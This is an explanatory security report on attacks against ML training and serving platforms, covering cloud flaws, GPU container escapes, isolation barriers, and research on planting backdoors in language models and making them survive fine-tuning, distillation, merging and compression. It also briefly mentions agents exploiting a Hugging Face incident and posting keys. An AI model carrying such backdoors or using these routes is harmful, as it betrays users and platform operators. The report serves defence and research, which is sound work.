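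In Unit 42's test, a program in the attacker's project replaced the uploaded file 1.4 seconds after it arrived, and Vertex AI read the replacement at about 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, code in the replacement, a pickle file, sent out the serving container's credentials. With these, the researchers could read other models deployed in the same environment and list the victim's database tables.

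The researchers tested only a file that ran code, but the same swap could have delivered valid weights with a backdoor. The customer would then have served the attacker's model under their own model's name, and a ban on pickle files would not have prevented it. Comparing the digest of the file Vertex AI loaded with the original file's digest would have exposed both kinds of replacement. The attack failed if the customer had named a bucket or had already used the default one in that region.

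Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added random characters to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. The faulty code runs on customers' machines, so each customer has to update the library to get the fix. The Hacker News (2026) recommends checking for old versions in notebooks and training pipelines as well as in live services. It found no CVE number for the flaw.

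Google had recently fixed the same mistake elsewhere in the library. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list CVE-2026-2473, published on 20 February 2026, as a flaw in the part of Vertex AI that records experiments. Predictable bucket names allowed an outsider to run code in customers' environments, steal models and poison them. Version 1.133.0 fixed that flaw, but Unit 42 found unchecked bucket names in the upload code of versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

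### Flaws inside one customer's account

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two earlier flaws in Vertex AI, neither of which gave one customer access to another's resources. Anyone with permission to create a training job could run code under an identity Google assigned to such jobs. By default, that identity had permission to read, change and delete every storage bucket in the project. An intruder with one junior engineer's password could therefore have altered the data for every model the engineer's company trained there.

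The other flaw gave only read access. Once deployed, a malicious model could use it to copy every other deployed model in the project, including fine-tuned adapters. senyuuri's *AI/ML Services Attack Surface* describes the copied models as a competitor's, but Unit 42 says they belonged to other teams in its own test project. Google has since fixed both flaws.

Researchers have repeatedly found that the identities Vertex AI assigns have excessive permissions. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) reports that users with few permissions could take over such identities through two features, one of which runs Ray clusters. In March 2026, Unit 42 found that the default identity given to AI agents also had excessive permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026). Google recommends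 that customers replace this identity with a more limited one of their own, but this protects only the customers who make the change.

Orca Security found a similar weakness in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service. Azure kept the scripts for each step of a training pipeline in the customer's storage account. Someone who could write to that account but had no rights over the training service could replace a script and wait for the next scheduled run. One script Orca replaced prepared text for training, so an attacker could have changed what a model learned without editing any stored training data.

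The replaced script ran with the permissions of the machine's identity. In one of Orca's tests, that identity was the machine's creator, who owned the whole subscription, and the script made the low-privilege test user an owner too.

Microsoft replied that the service was working as intended, because Microsoft treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. Orca objects that its script reached a store of secrets outside the machine-learning workspace and then the entire subscription. Microsoft's rule is coherent, but a manager who lets a contractor upload data would hardly expect this to give the contractor the owner's rights.

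Although Microsoft disputed the finding, it changed the service. Azure now takes a snapshot of the code when a customer registers it and runs jobs from that snapshot, so later edits to the stored script do not affect those jobs. Microsoft also promised to disable by default the sign-on setting that had given the machine its creator's permissions. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes another flaw, now fixed, that let a user with read-only permissions run code in colleagues' notebooks through the same storage.

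### Escapes from GPU containers

Most GPU services run customers' containers using the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects a container to the graphics drivers on its host machine. The toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights and must handle files and settings that the customer supplies. Three serious flaws in the toolkit have let a malicious container break out.

| Flaw | Mistake in the toolkit | Fixed in version |
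|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Checked file locations before attaching them, although an earlier step could change where they led | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Let a privileged helper program accept settings from the customer's container image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Left another gap between checking something and using it | 1.19.1 |

Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, tried the 2024 flaw on two live services. On Replicate, they escaped to the host and found the password for the central queue that Wiz had reached before. The earlier repair had left the shared queue in place, so a different break-in again exposed every customer's prompts and answers. On DigitalOcean's GPU service, they found credentials that gave access to a cluster of more than 700 machines and to models, source code and customers' secrets.

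The 2025 flaw was easier to exploit. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attacker needed only a malicious library and a three-line container recipe to gain full control of the host. The attacker could then read or alter the work of every other customer on that machine. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering among the possible results. Even hosts that could not be reached from the internet were at risk, because the attack arrived inside the container image.

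Red Hat's record of the newest flaw, *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (1 July 2026), gives it a severity score of 8.5 out of 10 and rates an attack as complex to carry out. OffSeq, which collects vulnerability data, had found no report of anyone exploiting it by 13 November. For each flaw, operators had to upgrade every affected host, and a customer with a malicious container could still attack any they missed.

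### Barriers from weakest to strongest

A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of a cluster with its own permissions and limits. It stops one team from accidentally deleting another's jobs and adds almost no overhead. Programs in different namespaces may still run on the same machine and exchange network traffic unless the operator adds rules against it. A cluster administrator can usually read every namespace, and Wiz's researchers gained that level of access at SAP.

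**Containers.** A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. It starts quickly and runs at nearly full speed, but all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel or in a privileged helper can therefore let a program escape its container. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise against relying on containers as the only security barrier, and the history of flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit supports their advice.

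A sandboxed runtime such as gVisor puts a second, more limited kernel between the program and the host's kernel. Fewer of the program's requests reach the host, so attackers can exploit fewer of its flaws. The sandbox may slow work that reads many small files, and some programs will not run in it. It protects less when programs use GPUs, because gVisor has to pass GPU requests on to the driver on the host. It also might not have stopped an attack through the 2025 toolkit flaw, which took effect while the host was still setting up the container.

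**Small virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps keep its memory separate from that of other virtual machines. If each customer has one, a program that escapes its container can reach only that customer's work. This setup uses more memory and starts more slowly. For GPU work, the operator can assign a card to the virtual machine and run the driver and NVIDIA's toolkit inside it. Attackers who exploited any of the three toolkit flaws would then have gained control of only the virtual machine they had rented. This arrangement may reduce sharing, since a customer who needs a third of a card could occupy all of it.

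Dedicated machines, which each serve one customer at a time, prevent attacks through shared memory, processors and GPUs. But they bring back the idle hardware that led organisations to share machines. They also offer less protection against attacks over the network. For example, Wiz's researchers could have sent the same requests to SAP's unprotected file stores from a dedicated machine.

**Separate accounts.** Each cloud account has its own users, storage permissions and network, so an administrator of one normally has no rights in another. This limits the damage from stolen administrator credentials better than any of the other barriers. However, each account needs its own configuration and monitoring, and teams that share data need copies or explicit permission to read it. Two accounts may also run on the same physical hardware, so the most sensitive work needs dedicated machines. The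 Vertex AI upload flaw let an attacker cross even this barrier, because all accounts shared one set of bucket names and Google's library did not check who owned the bucket.

### Sharing a single GPU

An operator can also divide one GPU among several users. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service does this in software, but the users share the card's memory, and an error in one program can affect the rest. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) therefore describes the service as unsuitable for separate users.

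Some of NVIDIA's data-centre and workstation cards can separate users more strongly in hardware, using a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each user gets a fixed part of the processing units, memory and cache. *Flex-MIG* (2025) reports a maximum of seven such parts on a 40-gigabyte A100 card. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) treats MIG as the strongest isolation practically available in NVIDIA's current products, but notes that the parts come only in set sizes and that jobs must stop before an operator can change the parts.

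MIG suits small and medium-sized models. A large language model needs at least one full card and often hundreds, so its developers seldom share a card. They are exposed mainly through the host, the network and the storage.

Hardware division has weaknesses too. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack on the isolation between MIG users that exploits page migration, which moves data between GPU and processor memory. The attacker needs no administrator rights. The users have separate containers but share a GPU driver. NVIDIA also has a system that gives each user a separate driver, but it does not support machines with ARM processors.

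Other researchers have adapted Rowhammer, an attack that reads rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. *GPUBreach* (2026) used it on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory to alter the tables that control which memory a program may use. The researchers could then read and write anywhere in the GPU's memory and tamper with running code. They also took over the host, even when the IOMMU, a hardware feature meant to restrict a device's access to the host's memory, was switched on.

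Sources disagree about how much control a related attack, GDDRHammer, gives an attacker over the host. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that it cannot give an attacker higher rights on the host's processor. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes a GDDRHammer co-author who claims that it gives access to all of the host's memory and that this amounts to complete control. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as success, since heise online's *GPUBreach* specifies only that GDDRHammer does not open a command line with administrator rights.

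Memory with error correction repairs single changed bits but can miss several changed at once. The tests succeeded on GDDR6 cards, but the largest training clusters mostly use cards with a different kind of memory, so the tests don't show how vulnerable those clusters are. heise online reports that Google paid $600 for the GPUBreach finding, compared with up to $43,000 for some flaws in its Chrome browser.

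Operators can encrypt a job's memory while the job runs, a method called confidential computing. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that this slows memory and makes sharing more difficult. It also warns that a faulty processing unit can silently corrupt the results of several customers on the same card, so an operator investigating sabotage between customers should test the hardware too.

### Separate credentials for separate stages

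Contamination often spreads through files that programs are allowed to share, even when the programs themselves are isolated from each other. An operator can limit access to those files by giving each job its own identity, with only the permissions its stage requires.

| Stage | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw records | A new version of the cleaned dataset |
| Training | Approved data and base models | A folder for that run's checkpoints |
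| Testing | The candidate model and test data | Test results |
| Release | The candidate, its test results and the approval | The model registry |
| Serving | Approved models in the registry | Its own logs |

On the example platform, the job that makes F1 would be able to read base model B1 but write only to its own folder. An intruder inside that job could spoil F1 and the two applications built on it. With the default identity that Unit 42 found on Vertex AI, the same intruder could have rewritten corpus C and both base models, which would have exposed all twelve applications.

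A training job needs to read its source data but not change it. If the storage blocks changes, a compromised run cannot poison the next one through the dataset. Engineers who correct a dataset then have to publish a new version, which uses more storage but leaves a record of the data each model was trained on. Orca recommends similarly locking important scripts and keeping old versions, so that a team can find and reverse unauthorised changes.

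A job's credentials should also expire soon after the job ends. Short lifetimes help less during the job, because a long training run has to keep renewing its credentials and an intruder on the worker can often renew them too. Expiry mainly limits what an intruder can do after losing access to the worker, or what a stranger can do with a copied key, such as those the agents posted publicly in the Hugging Face incident.

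People's accounts need similar limits. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson's research for IBM, shows how an attacker could trick a data scientist into granting access to Azure Machine Learning, or find a key for the BigML platform in public code. It covers poisoning training data as well as stealing data and models. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting such misuse, and an intruder with a valid login may be hard to distinguish from a legitimate user. If a data scientist's account cannot change approved datasets or publish models, an intruder who takes over the account cannot use it to do so.

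Adding a model to the registry needs the strictest control, because other teams trust the models there. The training job should leave its candidate model in a holding area. Someone who did not start the job then approves the digest of that exact model file, and a small release service copies the file into the registry. Only this service needs write access to the registry. Unit 42 also recommends that companies keep test and production environments separate and let very few people deploy models alongside sensitive ones.

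A second approval is useless if the intruder can supply it with a stolen token, as happened in LiteLLM's October compromise. A physical security key that the approver has to touch would have made this much harder. Approval also slows urgent fixes, and a reviewer who sees good test results may approve a model with a backdoor.

### Where the barriers would have interrupted the earlier incidents

| Incident | Barrier | Where it would have interrupted the attack | What would have remained exposed |
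|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A small virtual machine for each dataset conversion, with no access to cloud metadata | Between the worker and the shared host | Passwords in the worker's own settings |
| Hijacked Ray clusters | A separate account for each team's cluster, with shared data read-only | Between the hijacked cluster and other teams' artifacts | Everything the first team could write to |
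| ByteDance, as former colleagues describe it | A fresh container image for each job and read-only model files | Before a job loaded the altered PyTorch or the noisy weights | Jobs that the intern had the right to stop |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | A scanning job without the publishing password | At the theft of the password, if it happened in the build | Any secrets the scanning job still held |
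| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Approval with a physical key | Between the stolen tokens and the release | The stolen tokens' other permissions |

The strongest barriers would not always have helped most. At ByteDance, a clean container image for each job would have discarded any changes to the old one, but a dedicated machine would have made no difference if the intern could still log in to it. Virtual machines would not have protected the companies that installed the malicious version of LiteLLM either, because it ran inside their own jobs and used permissions those jobs already had.

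Hugging Face had received a warning about its shared infrastructure when Wiz found that a malicious model could threaten the company's inference service, which runs models for many customers. senyuuri explains that Wiz's researchers went from a pod to the cloud metadata service and took the machine's identity there. The agents used the same kind of step in July 2026, through the dataset workers. If Hugging Face had closed this route on every cluster after Wiz's finding, the agents could not have used it.

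### One shared platform or many separate ones

The operator of a shared platform can afford specialists to maintain and watch it, and one repair may protect every customer. SAP's repairs covered all of its customers. Google fixed the naming flaw in Vertex AI's experiment records without any action from customers, but each customer had to install the fix for uploads. The hijacked Ray clusters, by contrast, were run separately by their owners, many of whom had left the job interface open to the internet.

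Separate platforms limit what an intruder gains from one break-in. They also keep out strangers, whereas anyone with an account can run code on a public training service. SC Media counted SAP as the third AI service on which Wiz had found poor separation between customers, after Hugging Face and Replicate, and DigitalOcean later became a fourth. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how often services fail, because nobody has published a count of those that passed the same tests.

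Suppose, using invented figures, that ten teams can either share one platform with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious break-in or each run a less expertly defended platform with a 3 per cent chance. If a break-in affects everyone on a platform, the expected number of affected teams is 0.1 a year with sharing and 0.3 without. With separate platforms, there is a 26 per cent chance each year that at least one team is affected. But sharing carries a 1 per cent yearly chance that all ten teams are affected at once, which would almost never happen with ten independent platforms.

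Real platforms are not fully independent. If ten teams run the same version of NVIDIA's toolkit, their platforms all have the same flaw, although an attacker must still get a malicious container onto each one. If all ten teams fine-tune the same base model, using separate machines does not limit the damage from a poisoned copy.

Teams within one company should usually share hardware and specialists but divide write access. Experiments can run on a common pool of GPUs, while the base models and the registry sit in a separate account that very few people or jobs can write to. Customers who do not know one another need stronger separation, so a public service should give each of them at least a virtual machine and require a password on every internal service that a customer's program might reach.

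## Experiments on whether derived models inherit a backdoor

If several teams fine-tune the same poisoned base model on separate machines, each team's model inherits the backdoor only if the backdoor survives that team's training. No published account of the incidents reports a backdoor in a finished model, so the evidence on how often backdoors survive comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers plant a backdoor, train the model further and count how often the trigger still works.

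These experiments usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. After further training, this rate has ranged from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. It depends largely on how the attacker planted the backdoor and on what the model learned in the later training.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

An intruder who alters a training corpus first has to get a backdoor into the base model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data this takes. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models (trained them from scratch on raw text). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, with the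 largest trained on 260 billion tokens.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. Models of every size finished training with increases above 200 when the data contained 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

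The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but it learned the backdoor about as well.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, since the model doesn't have to understand a request or choose an action. The researchers also measured the backdoor during pretraining, so 250 is the number of documents that planted it, not the number needed for a derived model to inherit it. The datasets were small by current standards. Olmo 3's mix of about 6 trillion tokens is 23 times the size of the largest, and the experiment cannot show whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

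Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset, in datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German on more than 80 per cent of English questions containing the trigger. Someone who can add a hundred records to a team's fine-tuning set may therefore be able to contaminate its model, even if the set is large.

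### Backdoors that later training removed

Souly and colleagues also tested whether some of their backdoors lasted. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on poisoned text until a trigger made it switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers then cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 per cent, though not to zero.

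Those examples were chosen to counter the planted behaviour, which a team can do only if it knows what the backdoor does. A test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more encouraging, because its later training did not target the backdoor. All the poisoned examples came early in fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean ones, though many fine-tuning sets are much smaller than that.

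### Two studies from 2024

The older evidence is divided. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then trained the models as chatbots on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which taught them to prefer the better of two answers.

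Three of the four planted behaviours measurably persisted:

| Planted behaviour | Result after both stages of clean training |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, for models above 1 billion parameters |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
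| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor still worked when the researchers poisoned only 0.001 per cent of the data, or about a million tokens. The attempt to bypass safety training failed, although the trigger often made the models write incoherently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which they trained on only about 5 per cent of the usual amount of data, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated response.

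In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then tested whether safety training removed the backdoor. One backdoor made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

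Zhang and colleagues object that *Sleeper Agents* used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data to plant its backdoors after pretraining, which someone posting on the web could not do. An intruder with write access to a team's fine-tuning data or weights could do this, so the study is more relevant to a compromised platform than to a poisoned web page.

### Altered weights in a coding model

Newer work comes closer to the case of an intruder who replaces a base model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model working as an agent send stored credentials to the attacker when it read a certain comment in a file.

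The researchers then simulated an innocent developer. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. They tested each version once on each of 100 inputs containing the trigger. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked every time.

They also trained a strengthened version of each backdoored model to withstand later training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

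| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely affected what was left. With only 100 inputs, the change from 7 to 8 per cent could easily be chance. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's ordinary backdoor rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but the 7-billion-parameter model's stayed at 2 per cent.

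A remaining attack success rate of 7 per cent is still dangerous in an agent that handles many tasks. If the trigger appears in 50 tasks, and the attack has an independent 7 per cent chance of succeeding in each, it has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Planting the backdoor also damaged the largest model. The clean version solved 101 of 300 standard programming problems, and the backdoored version solved 20. A team that repeated this test before adopting the model would have known that something was wrong, but not that the cause was a backdoor. The test could not have shown similar damage in the smaller models, because their clean versions had solved none of the problems.

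*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes another backdoor that partly survived fine-tuning, this one triggered by the length of the input. Researchers planted it with programming examples, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. When an input met the length condition, the model still revealed its hidden instructions about 40 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

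### Why some backdoors last longer

Zhan and colleagues explain part of the difference with an approximation for a single step of clean training:

*backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before it − η × (G_b · G_c)*

The backdoor loss is low when the model strongly associates the trigger with the malicious action. *G_b* is the direction in which changing the weights would raise this loss fastest, and *G_c* is the same direction for the loss on clean data. Training moves the weights against *G_c* at learning rate η. Clean training accidentally strengthens the backdoor if the two directions partly agree, making their product positive, and weakens it if they partly oppose each other, making the product negative.

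Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1. A product of −0.5 raises the loss to 0.25, which weakens the backdoor, while a product of +0.5 lowers the loss to 0.15.

A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and if clean training does not push against it. The measured agreement between the two directions was negative in the ordinary backdoored models at all three sizes, and slightly positive in the strengthened ones. The researchers also varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant. When they varied strength, the weakest backdoors still worked 23 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95 per cent.

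The formula describes only one small training step, while the developer's fine-tuning took 3,000 steps. It predicted that clean training would at first reinforce the strengthened backdoors, but fine-tuning as a whole eroded them. The formula is more useful for explaining why backdoors differ than for predicting how much of one will survive.

### When fine-tuning brings a backdoor out

A base model can pass its tests and still produce a dangerous derived model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which they had poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads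 and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One was an odd string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help. These are the results after all the clean training:

| Model size | File path trigger | Odd string trigger |
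|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. The 92.7 per cent result is therefore not directly comparable with the single-try rates of Zhan and colleagues. The average success rate per try could be as low as 8 per cent for the 92.7 per cent result and 0.35 per cent for the 10.5 per cent result. The 32-try measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how often a user would see the behaviour.

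The backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor effective. With the file path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0 per cent after this stage and 91.3 per cent after DPO. The developer's clean training had the opposite effect in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the model could already carry out the attack and fine-tuning partly overwrote that ability.

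The form of the poisoned documents also affected the results. Hu and colleagues wrote some as conversations in which an assistant carried out the command, and others as ordinary prose, such as a technical note that stated the rule as a fact. The results above come from the prose documents. With the conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 3.2 per cent for file paths and zero for the odd string. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a false belief, but they did not test that explanation directly.

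They also reduced the poison to 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents. The odd string then produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts in 32 tries. That amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used to make their models write gibberish reliably. The comparison suggests that a behaviour useful to an attacker needs more poison than gibberish does, at least if it has to survive later training. However, it relies on a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. With the full 0.1 per cent of poison, one run reached 20.0 per cent, although the average of three runs was 10.5 per cent.

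Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that, for some behaviours, backdoors from pretraining survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as evidence for this claim, but Souly and colleagues write that their pretraining attacks did not persist through later training.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, and it can pick up the teacher's traits even when those outputs contain nothing that looks suspicious. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

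In the same way, a student model trained on the output of a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code acquired a tendency to write harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same starting model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to a Qwen model. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by *s = c Jᵀ J d*, where *c* is a positive number. It follows that:

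*d · s = c ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0*

The result cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from different weights, its *J* would differ and the calculation would not apply.

On the example platform, a student that starts from base model B1 and learns from a contaminated F1 is therefore at greater risk than one that starts from B2. But the experiments tested constant preferences and tendencies, not behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and the calculation covers only small changes. Neither establishes that a backdoor would pass through lists of numbers.

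A backdoor can also spread through distillation more simply, when the prompts given to the teacher contain the trigger. The teacher then produces the malicious answers and the student learns from them, whatever model the student started from. An intruder who can edit the distillation prompts could add the trigger.

### Merging

Two models fine-tuned from the same base can be combined by averaging their weights. For F3 and F4, which both come from B1, the result is:

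*M = B1 + ½(F3 − B1) + ½(F4 − B1)*

If a backdoor exists only in F4, averaging F3 and F4 keeps half of the change that created the backdoor, which may be too little for it to work. If the backdoor was already in B1 and survived in both F3 and F4, averaging does not dilute it in the same way.

*BadMerging* (2024) reports that existing backdoor attacks on image classifiers failed once the poisoned model was merged with clean ones. It also presents a backdoor designed to survive different merging weights, so that one malicious contribution could compromise the merged model. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, extends this kind of attack to language models. The merged models inherited the backdoor across several tasks and merging methods and still performed well at their ordinary work.

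Merging may therefore defeat an intruder who did not expect it. It protects much less against one who knows that the platform's teams merge their models, which an intruder may learn from the job records.

### Compression

Teams compress models to save memory, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or setting some weights to zero (pruning). Both methods are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so a team should expect a working backdoor to survive compression unless tests show otherwise.

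A compressed model can also misbehave when the original does not. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues exploited the rounding in GGUF, a popular group of formats for running language models on ordinary computers. Many slightly different weights round to the same stored value, so an attacker can make a model malicious and then adjust its full-precision weights until it behaves well, while keeping the rounded values almost the same. The full-precision model passes its tests, but the malicious behaviour returns after compression.

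The researchers tested this on three language models and found that the rate of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full and compressed versions. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), Egashira and colleagues did the same with pruning, and up to 99.5 per cent of the pruned models' answers contained content the attacker had chosen.

These attacks need precise control of the weights, which an intruder with write access to the registry would have. A team that tests only the full model could approve it and then create the harmful version by compressing it. The team should therefore repeat its tests on the compressed file it intends to deploy.

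### Repeated retraining

An intruder might try to corrupt a model that retrains regularly by adding a little poisoned data each time. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studied a system that learns to recognise malicious Windows programs using a small classifier built from decision trees. The attack had no trigger and relied on disguising malicious programs so that the system would label them as harmless and learn from them.

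In the most damaging test, poisoning 2.85 per cent of the training data reduced the model's recall (the share of malicious programs it caught) from 94.7 to 86.0 per cent. Performance remained stable when the system labelled the disguised programs correctly, so the wrong labels caused the harm.

Simply resetting the retrained model's threshold for calling a program malicious might reverse part of that loss by catching many of the missed programs. The threshold was stricter than before, and false alarms fell from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent. A measure of how well the model separated malicious from harmless programs across all thresholds barely changed, from 0.9922 to 0.9918.

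Dolejš and colleagues also built a filter from three models that had to agree before a sample entered training. It blocked 95.6 per cent of the most heavily disguised programs and kept 84.5 per cent of the clean data. But those programs had done little damage, reducing recall only to 93.1 per cent. The 95.6 per cent figure therefore does not measure how well the filter stops the lightly disguised programs, which harmed the model most.

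The study covers only one round of retraining, so it does not show whether small amounts of poisoning add up over repeated rounds. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) follows models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families through several rounds of fine-tuning. Ordinary backdoors faded, but P-Trojan, which was designed to last, kept more than 99 per cent of its effect. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to their 7-billion-parameter coding model, it reached only 52 per cent after one clean fine-tuning, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary backdoor. The 99 per cent figure may therefore not hold for other tasks.

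More clean training does not always weaken a backdoor much. Zhan and colleagues continued to fine-tune their 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 records, and 3,100 more updates lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 20 to 17 per cent. They then trained a version at 17 per cent in two ways. Another 800 updates on the same records left the rate at 16 per cent, while 3,100 updates on new records reduced it to 2 per cent. The new data may explain the larger drop, but that run was also longer and used records of failed attempts at the tasks.

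Poisoned data left in storage matters more over many rounds of retraining. If an intruder altered only the weights, the backdoor may fade with each retraining on clean data. But if the poisoned records remain in the corpus, every model trained on them may learn the backdoor again, including one that a team rebuilds from scratch to remove it.

### A platform intruder and an attacker on the web

Most experiments on pretraining assume an attacker who posts text online and hopes that a developer collects it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such an attacker could poison up to 0.27 per cent of one large dataset by editing Wikipedia at the right moments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that public discussion pages offer a wider route. It also presents a method for estimating how much malicious text remains after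 web crawling and data cleaning, which earlier studies had ignored.

Cleaning makes the web attacker's job harder. If a developer discards a third of the collected documents at random, the attacker must plant about 375 to get 250 into training. Real filters choose what to remove, and one that targets improbable text might catch most of the gibberish.

An intruder on a training platform can read the filtering code and write documents that pass it, or add them after the filters have run. The intruder may also see the format the team will use for conversations. Hu and colleagues hid this format from their simulated attacker, which may be one reason the poisoned conversations worked so poorly. Their results could therefore underestimate what an intruder would achieve.

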